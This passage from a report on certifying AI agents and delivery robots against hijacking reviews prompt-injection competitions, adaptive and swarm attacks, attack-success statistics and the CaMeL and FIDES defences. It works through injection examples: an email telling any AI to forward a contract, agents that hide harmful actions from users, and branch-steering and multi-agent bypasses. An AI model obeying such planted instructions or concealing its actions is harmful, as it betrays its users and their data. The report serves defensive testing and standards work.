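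The two-minute limit restricts the available safeguards. A company can ask a second employee to confirm an order for the whole area, but it hardly has time for people to review the order for each of several hundred cars. It also has little time to call the fire department back to check that the message is genuine, so the message must be well authenticated.

California's rules for deploying driverless cars also require the maker to certify that its cars meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and false control commands. This wording covers a forged command to a car better than a forged message to the company that tricks its staff into sending the cars a genuine command.

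An examiner who checks only that a fleet responds within two minutes tests the function's benefit but not its danger. The examiner could also try a forged emergency message and a stolen employee login, and record how many cars each could move or stop. The examination should also check who can cancel an order, since a fleet that an impostor can halt in two minutes may take much longer to restart.

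## How is resistance to hijacking tested, and what do the results mean?

An examiner who sends a driverless-taxi company a forged emergency message can soon tell whether that message works, but it is much harder to tell whether any other message would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the tester tried the wrong thing or stopped too early. With AI agents, the same attack can also succeed on one try and fail on the next, so test results are percentages, which can change enormously with the tester's methods.

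### How testers examine connected machines

Testing a connected machine usually begins with a threat analysis, much like the risk assessment that Regulation 155 requires of car makers. The testers list the ways an attacker could get into the machine and concentrate on the most serious, so a route missing from the list will probably go untested.

The next step is often a penetration test. The testers may start with only what a stranger could find out, or the maker may save them time by handing over source code and a login. Their report shows what they achieved in the time they had, perhaps two weeks. A better team, or the same team with another month, might have got further.

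Fuzzing is a more automated test in which a program sends a device huge numbers of malformed or random inputs and watches for crashes and other odd behaviour. It is cheap and finds mistakes that nobody thought to look for, but it needs some sign that an input has caused trouble. Unitree's robots, for example, ran commands hidden in Wi-Fi details. Such commands need not make a robot crash, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes could have triggered the flaw without detecting it.

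Public contests use prize money to attract outside researchers. At Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, held in Tokyo in January, contestants attacked products such as in-car media systems and electric vehicle chargers. Contestants prepare their attacks beforehand, so a break-in that takes minutes on stage may have taken months to develop. A product that nobody breaks into may be secure, or it may just have attracted little interest.

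Once a conventional software flaw is found, an attack on it often works reliably, and the maker can test a repair by repeating the attack. Prompt injection is less predictable. An agent may ignore a malicious instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, and a repair that blocks one wording may not block another. Researchers therefore make many attempts and report an *attack success rate*. Some define this as the share of attempts that work, and others as the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

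### A public competition against 13 models

In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. AI companies and two government institutes helped plan the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results.

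Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant, acting as the attacker, write part of what the agent would read. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other agents wrote software or operated a computer through its screen.

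The participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer.

In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

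The concealment condition also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the judge's conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the conditions in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment matters more for an email assistant, whose user might otherwise notice and undo the damage, than for a delivery robot, which can drive into traffic whether or not it reports a change of route.

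Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. They also asked the companies to switch off any filters outside the model. These conditions favour the attacker, but "upper bound" is too strong, since a more skilful attacker could do better with the same information. Participants' experience varied widely, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The 0.5% is an average over beginners and experts, so an expert's own rate could be much higher.

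### Fixed and adapted attacks on browser agents

People have already put prompt injections on real websites. For *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the AI company Perplexity and two universities collected injections from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They built 32,187 test pages around these injections, keeping the injections unchanged but rewriting the surrounding text to protect privacy.

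The main test of attacks on agents tried 1,024 tasks on each of seven models in a closed test environment. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, one AI model studied what the agent had done, another rewrote the injection, and the agent started the same task again. This continued until the attack reached its goal or had used up 64 attempts. An attack that the attacker revises in response to the target's behaviour is an *adaptive attack*.

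The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. With revision, the rates rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five models. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for the newest agents.

The fixed attacks were also a poor guide to which model was safest. GPT-5.5 had the best result against them, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 once the attacks were adapted. Kimi K2 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 against the fixed attacks, at 0.59%, but had the worst result against the adapted ones, at 95%. A buyer who relied on fixed attacks could have chosen the model that was easiest to hijack.

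Both kinds of result are useful. The fixed injections are closer to what an agent encounters on the web today, where an attacker may write one text for every visitor. The adapted ones show what an attacker could do after choosing a particular agent and practising on it. Someone who wants to steal from a delivery company could buy access to the model the company uses and practise in private, so the company might see only the final, successful attack.

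Attack success also depended on the attacker's goal. Some goals required the agent only to give a false or unwanted answer, while others required it to change something, for instance by using a tool. Attacks on Sonnet 5 achieved 41% of the answer goals and 8% of the goals that required a change, compared with 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5. An examiner of a robot would care mostly about attacks that make it do something, so the overall figure could be misleading.

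### A swarm of attacking agents

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave the attacker more help by assigning 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, to each attack. The agents could post notes for one another and look up the most promising attempts so far. Each agent could test up to 20 versions of the attack on the target, for a maximum of 320 per scenario.

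The test used 100 artificial scenarios. In one, the target agent books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record a user's blood pressure and heart rate with another tool. An attack succeeded only if the agent's tool call matched the attacker's choice almost exactly. The researchers chose mostly attack goals that were harmless in themselves, because a model might refuse a dangerous request just because it is dangerous, which would not show whether the model could tell its user's instructions from the attacker's.

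Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. In the main comparison, it resisted three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts. When Argon itself ran the attacking agents, it resisted 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and the full 320 in 66. A second table in the paper gives 99.1% instead of 100% for one of the weaker attackers, so the perfect scores may be slightly off. Two other attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also got through in about 3% of scenarios.

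Throughout these experiments, the models ran without the safety classifiers and other protections against prompt injection that Google places around them. The results therefore measure the model alone, and a product with those protections would probably do better.

Other models did much worse against the strongest attacker. At the full budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10 of the 100 scenarios, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in one. Because the attacker's goals were mostly harmless, these figures don't measure how often the models would take a harmful action such as sending a user's passwords to a stranger. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine several harmless-looking steps to cause damage. With a robot, even a single instruction that is harmless in most places, such as "turn left", may be dangerous in others.

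In a smaller test, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini's outer defences on and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. With those defences off, Gemini had resisted the strongest attacker in only one of 100 scenarios. The whole difference can't be credited to the defences, because the attacker, the number of attempts and the scenarios also changed.

### What a rate of 0.5% implies

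An attack with a 0.5% success rate per attempt can become likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one success. After 500 attempts, that chance rises to about 92%.

This calculation shows why a single-attempt rate isn't enough, but it assumes that attempts are independent, like throws of a die, where earlier results don't help predict the next one. That assumption is doubtful because attacks on an AI agent differ from die throws in several ways.

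Attacks succeed much more often in some scenarios than in others, so the average success rate alone doesn't determine how often an attacker will succeed with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker with 100 independent attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 39% of scenarios. If the agent instead obeyed a quarter of attacks in one scenario out of 50 and none in the other 49, the average rate would still be 0.5%, but the attacker could succeed in only 2% of scenarios, however many attempts were available.

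The competition's results for Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of about 324 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have hijacked it in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they managed 13. Part of the gap may be because they made more attempts on some scenarios than on others.

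A later model shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attack would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The lower measured rate suggests that some of the attacks would have kept failing.

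An attacker that uses each failure to improve its next attempt can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 obeyed 0.49% of the original injections, so 64 independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded on about 27% of tasks. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 65%. The same calculation overestimated the attacker's success against Sonnet 5, predicting 73% when the actual rate was 31%.

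An attacker can also carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by having Argon, which started with no stored strategies, attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when Argon could not save what it learned, but in only 5% when Argon could save and reuse its successful strategies.

Finally, an attack that has worked once often works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, at least half of those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on it again. The 0.5% success rate on Opus 4.5 reflects how hard it was to find a working attack, but an attacker who has found one can expect a much higher rate. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the competition's scenarios and on nine models.

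The limits of an average success rate matter most for a fleet. If 2,000 robots use the same model, a hostile sign that works might mislead most of the robots that pass it, so many could fail on the same day. Another sign might mislead none. An average success rate of 0.5% therefore does not mean that each sign will mislead ten robots.

### When no attack succeeds

Even when a laboratory reports that no attack worked, the true success rate could be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So if all *n* attempts fail, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

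If 300 hijacking attempts all fail, that supports a claim that the success rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts.

The formula applies only to attacks like those in the test. Weaker Gemini models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in none of 100 scenarios, so by the formula, such attackers could break at most about 3% of similar scenarios. A stronger attacker then broke 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. The 3% estimate was reasonable only for the weaker attackers.

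An examiner should usually set *n* to the number of scenarios, not the number of attempts, though even scenarios may resemble one another. Each weaker attacker could make 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, or 15,000 in all. Using 15,000 as *n* would give a limit of 0.02%, which would be misleadingly low. Most of those attempts were revisions of earlier ones, so they provide much less evidence than 15,000 different attacks would.

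Results from one setting may also not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. If those attempts were independent, the attack success rate there was probably below 1.5%. With a graphical interface, however, the same model's first-attempt attack success rate was 17.8%, so a buyer could learn little from the coding result about an agent that works through a screen. A city could learn even less about a robot that reads street signs from a test of language models on office tasks.

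### What a test report has to state

Two of these studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time in the competition and 79% of the time after adaptation in *BrowseSafe++*. Both figures can be correct because the tests differed in nearly everything that affects the result.

| | Competition | Browser test | Swarm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 464 people of mixed skill | AI models revising existing injections | 16 cooperating AI agents |
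| Budget | About 272,000 attempts in total | Up to 64 attempts per task | Up to 320 attempts per scenario |
| Access | The conversation so far and the target action | What the agent did after each attempt | The agent's response, usually without its reasoning |
| Defences | Outer filters off | No added detector, except in one comparison | Outer defences off in the main tests |
| Success | Harmful action, usually concealed | The attacker's goal for that page | One particular tool call, usually harmless |
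| Rate counted per | Attempt | Task | Scenario |

A report should name the attacking model and its version, or describe the human testers' experience, because the score can depend heavily on the attacker. In the swarm test, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted another copy of itself in 73% of scenarios within 150 attempts, but resisted Argon in only 34%.

It should also say which techniques the attacker tried. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AutoPI* that an attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating a few tricks, leaving other weaknesses undiscovered. They cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to a single technique. The general attacker evidently underused a technique available to it.

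Their own tool works through a list of 132 ways to construct an injection, then improves those that fail. A laboratory could use such a list to show what it had covered, although the list would not include new techniques. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* includes another kind of coverage, based on the activations inside a neural network. A laboratory can measure this precisely, but a buyer cannot learn from it which techniques the testers tried.

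The budget is the number of attempts, and ideally also the computing time they take. In the browser test, attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded on 79% of tasks within eight attempts and on 94% within 64. Damianakis and Psounis found that one attempt with their tool took 0.6 seconds of computing on a graphics chip, while three other tools needed between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds once training was included. Limiting attackers to 100 attempts, rather than to a fixed amount of computing time, would therefore favour the slower tools.

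Running hundreds of attack attempts per scene is impractical on a physical robot. Testing 300 street scenes with 320 attempts each would take 96,000 trials, or more than two months of continuous work at one minute per trial. Testers would have to do most of the search in simulation, then repeat a smaller number of the best attacks on a real robot. The report should state the numbers for both, because a sign that works in simulation may fail in rain or at an angle.

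Access covers what the attacker knows and can observe. When the weaker attacker in the swarm test could read Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%. The competition told participants exactly which action to cause. In practice, a stranger on the street might not know what commands a robot has, while a former employee might know all of them. A certifier should match the access in the test to the threat model and state in the report that it has done so.

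The list of defences should describe the product as its customers will use it. Chen and colleagues added a detector that checks each web page before Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reads it. The detector blocked 95% of the pages with original injections. Against adaptive attacks, it reduced the success rate after 64 attempts only from 94% to 84%, so a certificate that mentioned only the 95% would have been badly misleading. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, and the agent completed 91% of its normal tasks instead of 98%. A report should include this drop, since an agent could be made secure by having it refuse to read anything, but it would then be useless.

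Testing without outer defences can still be worthwhile because it shows what happens if an attacker gets around a filter or a customer switches it off, and it lets researchers compare models directly. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A laboratory could also publish both figures, as long as readers can tell which one applies to the product on sale.

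The success criterion needs as much care as the attack, because an agent can do what its user asked and also do what the attacker wanted. In the browser test with the detector, both happened in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something. An examiner who checked only whether the robot delivered the meal could miss that it had also sent a stranger a picture of the customer's hallway.

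A useful test report for the delivery robot might state that an attacker using a named AI model made the robot leave its permitted route in 12 of 300 simulated street scenes. It would also state that the attacker had 200 attempts per scene, could see where the robot went but not its reasoning, and faced all the robot's normal defences. With these details, a city could compare the result with another maker's or ask for a test with a stronger attacker, which it could not do if a certificate recorded only "96% resistant".

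### Clause 11 of prEN 18282

Clause 11 of CEN and CENELEC's draft European standard for AI security covers verification and testing in about three pages. It sets out general requirements, the points in a system's life that trigger a test, and the types of test. These include tests for poisoning, adversarial attacks, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model. The clause also covers combined tests and red-team testing, in which the testers act as attackers.

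This structure has a clear place for some of the items that a good report needs. The part on adversarial testing has separate headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and carrying out the test, and stating assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, the last of which corresponds to access. The clause ends with a heading for acceptance criteria, where a provider would say what result is good enough.

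Clause 11 has no heading specifically for the attacker's strength, the number of attempts or the defences switched on. A careful provider would cover all three in the test design, but another could describe the attacker's knowledge in detail and then stop after ten attempts with an old model. Indirect prompt injection has no testing heading of its own either, so a provider would have to include it under adversarial or red-team testing. An examiner should check that the provider did so, because the draft defines an adversarial example narrowly.

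The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate limits for different kinds of system. The stated aim in the introduction is "an appropriate level of cybersecurity" given the system's purpose and surroundings. This suggests that each provider will set and justify its own limit, even though the draft's scope calls for objective criteria.

### Should there be a pass mark?

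No certification scheme described so far is known to set a common maximum attack success rate for AI agents. A medical device maker could include a limit in its change plan for the FDA, but the limit would apply only to that device. China's vehicle standard has fixed tests, but they cover the security of the vehicle's connections, software and data, not hostile text that an AI agent reads.

A common pass mark would make certificates easier to compare and harder to obtain with a weak product. It would also prevent makers from deciding what is acceptable after seeing their results. Makers already have to meet similar numerical limits for braking distances and exhaust gases.

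Unlike a measurement of braking distance, the result of a hijacking test depends on how skilled the attacker is. Suppose a system passed if attacks succeeded in no more than 5% of scenarios within 150 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon would pass easily with any of the weaker Gemini models as the attacker, but fail with Argon itself as the attacker. Makers who could choose the attacker could therefore get a pass by choosing a weak one.

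A fixed set of attacks would remove that choice, but developers can train their models to resist the attacks in the set. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now obey fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition. Yet their swarm found attacks that worked on Argon in a third of scenarios. The benchmark can reveal that a model has fallen behind, but a good score is no longer much evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker.

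A pass mark would therefore need a standard test. An authority could specify the attacking model, the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the system's defences, and keep the test scenarios secret. It could then set limits according to the consequences of an attack. For example, it might tolerate some successful attacks that make a robot wait at the kerb, but allow none in 3,000 scenarios that send it into the road. Even that result would support only the claim that attackers of the same ability would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

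The authority would also have to replace the attacking model regularly. The weakest and strongest Gemini attackers in the swarm test both come from recent generations of Gemini, and switching from the weakest to the strongest was enough to break a perfect score. A certificate could deal with this by naming the attacker used and giving a date for the next test.

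## Can a design limit what a hijacker achieves?

An examiner could certify a property that holds even when an attacker has completely deceived the AI model, instead of measuring how often attacks succeed. For example, if a separate circuit on a delivery robot cuts motor power above walking pace, the robot stays slow no matter what commands its language model issues after reading an attacker's sign. The examiner has to check the circuit, but doesn't have to guess how persuasive future attackers will be.

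The best-known designs of this kind for software agents are Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025. They assume that a model may obey hostile text and restrict what the agent can do if it does.

### A hidden instruction in an unprotected agent

Suppose Maria asks her email agent to summarise the day's messages about a building project and send the summary to her manager. One message, from a stranger, contains an ordinary question followed by an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the file contract.pdf to an outside address.

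In an unprotected agent, a single model reads Maria's request, calls a tool that fetches the messages, and receives their text in the same conversation. It chooses its next action based on everything it has read. If it follows the stranger's instructions, it calls the email tool with the contract attached. The tool sends the email because the agent is allowed to send Maria's files. Maria gets her summary and may never notice that the contract was sent.

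### The same email in CaMeL

CaMeL uses two language models, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. In Maria's case, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads Maria's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets a summary and sends it to her manager.
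2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a rule checks the recipient, the content and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

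The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. If that model follows it, the worst it can do is return a false summary, because the program has no step that forwards the contract.

The tags matter more if Maria asks the agent to send the contract to the architect at the address in his latest email. The program then includes sending the file, and a forged email could supply the wrong address without changing any of the program's steps. A suitable rule would block sending the contract to an address that came from an untrusted email, or to anyone not listed as a reader of the file.

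### The same email in FIDES

FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one action at a time, so it can react to what it finds. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a reply based on one email shared by Alex and Priya and another shared by Alex and Marco. Only Alex may read both emails, so the agent can't decide on its own to send the reply to Marco.

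When Maria's agent fetches the messages, FIDES stores the untrusted text under a variable name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can use a quarantined model to summarise the text and then send the summary without reading it. It can also open the variable, but from then on FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted.

Two rules then apply. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted conversation, and data may go only to people entitled to read it. If the planner opened the stranger's email and tried to forward the contract, the attempt would break both rules, and FIDES would block it or ask Maria.

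Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as whether it proposes a meeting. For these, the quarantined model can answer just yes or no. A stranger can still influence that answer, but can't use it to pass on an instruction to forward a file.

### How much work the agents still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks with matching attacks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

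| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Same agent with the rules added | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all tasks, FIDES completed about 52% and the unprotected agent about 82%. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for instance, involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. The gap is smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

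With the rules on, no attack achieved a goal that the rules prohibited. However, the researchers had applied the label "untrusted" to every data field that the benchmark's attacks use. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, and an examiner of a real product couldn't assume that they were.

The evidence on CaMeL is more scattered. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The test used a version of CaMeL adapted to SecureClaw's set-up, so the task completion figure may be too low. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's data rules halved its success on the banking tasks.

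In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL without those rules on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL commits to a program before it sees any data, so the agent can't add a step if a search result shows that one is needed.

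Asking a person to approve blocked actions lets a system complete some of the tasks it would otherwise fail. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), FIDES had this option and, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, completed 75.7% of the AgentDojo tasks with about 37 approvals in total. A version that took the rules into account when planning completed 73.2% with about 19 approvals.

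That version can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so an email containing ten tasks requires one answer instead of ten. But if Maria vouched for the stranger's message without noticing the hidden line, the agent would trust that line too. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see frequent requests start to approve them without thinking.

### What the guarantees assume

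CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data can't add a step to the agent's program. Both designs assume that the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they would not stop an attacker who had altered a tool's description or given the planning model a backdoor that a file path in the user's own request could trigger.

Costa and colleagues also leave some leaks out of scope. An observer who can see which actions an agent takes, and in what order, might infer something about data that the agent never sent. Completely preventing such inferences would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

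The tracking itself can contain mistakes, and Garby and colleagues describe one in CaMeL. In a simplified example, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, and changes the note if the secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the program changes it. For a rich customer, the note therefore stays public and can be emailed to anyone, although it reveals that the balance is high. An outsider shouldn't be able to put such a program into CaMeL, but the planner might write one by accident.

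Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its tracking is correct. Two of 1,296 attacks still succeeded. The proof covers how information moves through the agent, and an attack can succeed without breaking the rules for that movement.

Someone also has to write the rules. CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as closing every incident report the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the complete program before it starts and rejects any that could break such a rule, though it sometimes rejects safe programs too.

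### Attacks from 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around CaMeL when several protected agents work together. In their test, they hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarised, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request, and the third agent's planner treated the entire request as its user's words. The third agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the details to an outside address.

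The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. However, the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unprotected, so the design is a better reason for confidence than the zero success rate. An examiner who certified each agent separately would have missed the weakness.

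When an agent operates a computer through its screen, its planner can't know in advance what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a program with many branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can send the agent down the cookie branch and on to the attacker's website. The attacker does this by choosing among steps already in the program, without adding any.

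*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87.8% of 74 such attacks succeeded against this design, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The tested design leaves out CaMeL's data rules because a click has no fixed meaning and may open a tab or confirm a payment. The 87.8% therefore doesn't measure how often these attacks would succeed against the full CaMeL.

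Zingrillo and colleagues' design, COBRA, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and what values it may send. It checks the messages leaving the computer instead of the clicks. COBRA stopped every attack in the researchers' own benchmark and kept 97% of normal performance. In four other benchmarks, it stopped 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Without an approved description of what a site's functions do, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so an attacker could still misuse a permitted site.

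### Early products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's data as trusted and public. A product could therefore truthfully claim to use FIDES and still treat hostile text from an unlabeled calendar tool as trusted. An examiner would need a list of all the agent's tools and would have to check each label.

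GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has an experimental version, which users must switch on and which has rules for only some of the assistant's tools. McKerchar states in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a blog post from the security company Sophos, that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Microsoft's releases don't really contradict this, because they are optional and incomplete.

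### Limits built into a machine

A robot can use the same approach, with hardware in place of some of the rules. Designers can put the language model and its internet connection on one network and the motors on another. A gateway between them passes only a few kinds of message, such as a direction and a speed within a set range, and rejects everything else, including new software for the brakes. The 2015 Jeep attack worked because the car lacked an effective barrier of this kind.

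A separate controller can also limit speed and force. Suppose a 40-kilogram robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs about 1 metre to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and over 3 metres to stop from twice that speed. If it doesn't brake, it hits with 45 joules at the lower speed and 180 joules at the higher one. A similar limit on the motor that closes the cargo bin can keep the lid from crushing a hand.

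These limits are independent only if the controller has its own sensors and the AI can't change the controller's settings. If the controller gets the robot's speed from the computer that runs the language model, a hijacker could report a false speed. An examiner can check that the limits are independent by taking over that computer and ordering the robot to go too fast.

The design also needs a planned response to losing the connection. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres during a two-second gap. Ali and colleagues point out that the delay in a cloud-controlled machine includes the time to send data both ways, wait for the cloud service and compute an answer. They conclude that fast safety functions usually have to run on the machine or close to it.

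The robot could require a signed message from its server several times a second and switch to a safe routine when the messages stop. On a pavement it could halt, but halfway across a road it should probably finish crossing using only its own sensors. Anyone with a radio jammer can trigger this routine, so an examiner should test it by cutting the connection at the most dangerous moments. The examiner should also check that the robot discards old commands when the connection returns.

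There is no settled way to certify all this. Ali and colleagues list certifying fallback routines and guaranteeing response times when the cloud service's speed varies among the field's open problems. A laboratory could test the halt on a pavement today, but it would have to decide for itself how many road crossings and kinds of failure to try.

The maker can require someone at the robot to confirm the most dangerous commands. Raising the speed limit or switching off obstacle avoidance might require turning a key on the machine, so that an attacker with a stolen administrator password couldn't do either remotely to the whole fleet, but legitimate changes would also require a visit to every robot. If the person confirms on a screen, the safety controller should generate the confirmation message, because a hijacked language model could describe a dangerous change as routine maintenance.

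A hijacked robot with all these protections can still do harm within its limits. It can deliver a meal to a thief or block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs. A hijacker with access to the fleet could stop every robot at once using only permitted commands. Tighter rules, such as a fixed list of streets, would prevent some of this, but they would also keep the robot from getting around unexpected roadworks.

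## Which incidents must be reported, and what follows for the certificate?

Someone who hijacks a fleet has got past defences that an examiner may have approved, even if built-in limits keep the fleet from hurting anyone. Authorities can respond only if they know about the hijacking, and in December 2026 the maker may have to tell them within a day, within a year or not at all, depending mainly on the type of product.

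### The duties in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe security incident | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk AI system | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases |
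| UN Regulation 155 | Results of the carmaker's monitoring, including new attacks | The approval authority or its testing body | At least once a year |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety problems with automated driving | The approval authority | Not yet in force |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier AI model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

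The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations start in December 2027, but makers have had to report incidents since 11 September 2026. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that this duty applies to products already on the market. It does not cover attacks the maker knew about before that date.

The European Union's Act requires a report in two cases, whether or not anyone is injured. The first is when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product without the system owner's permission. The second is a severe incident, which includes anything "capable of" weakening the product's protection of important data or functions, or of letting malicious code run on it.

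The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The maker must also inform affected users, but the Act does not set a deadline in hours.

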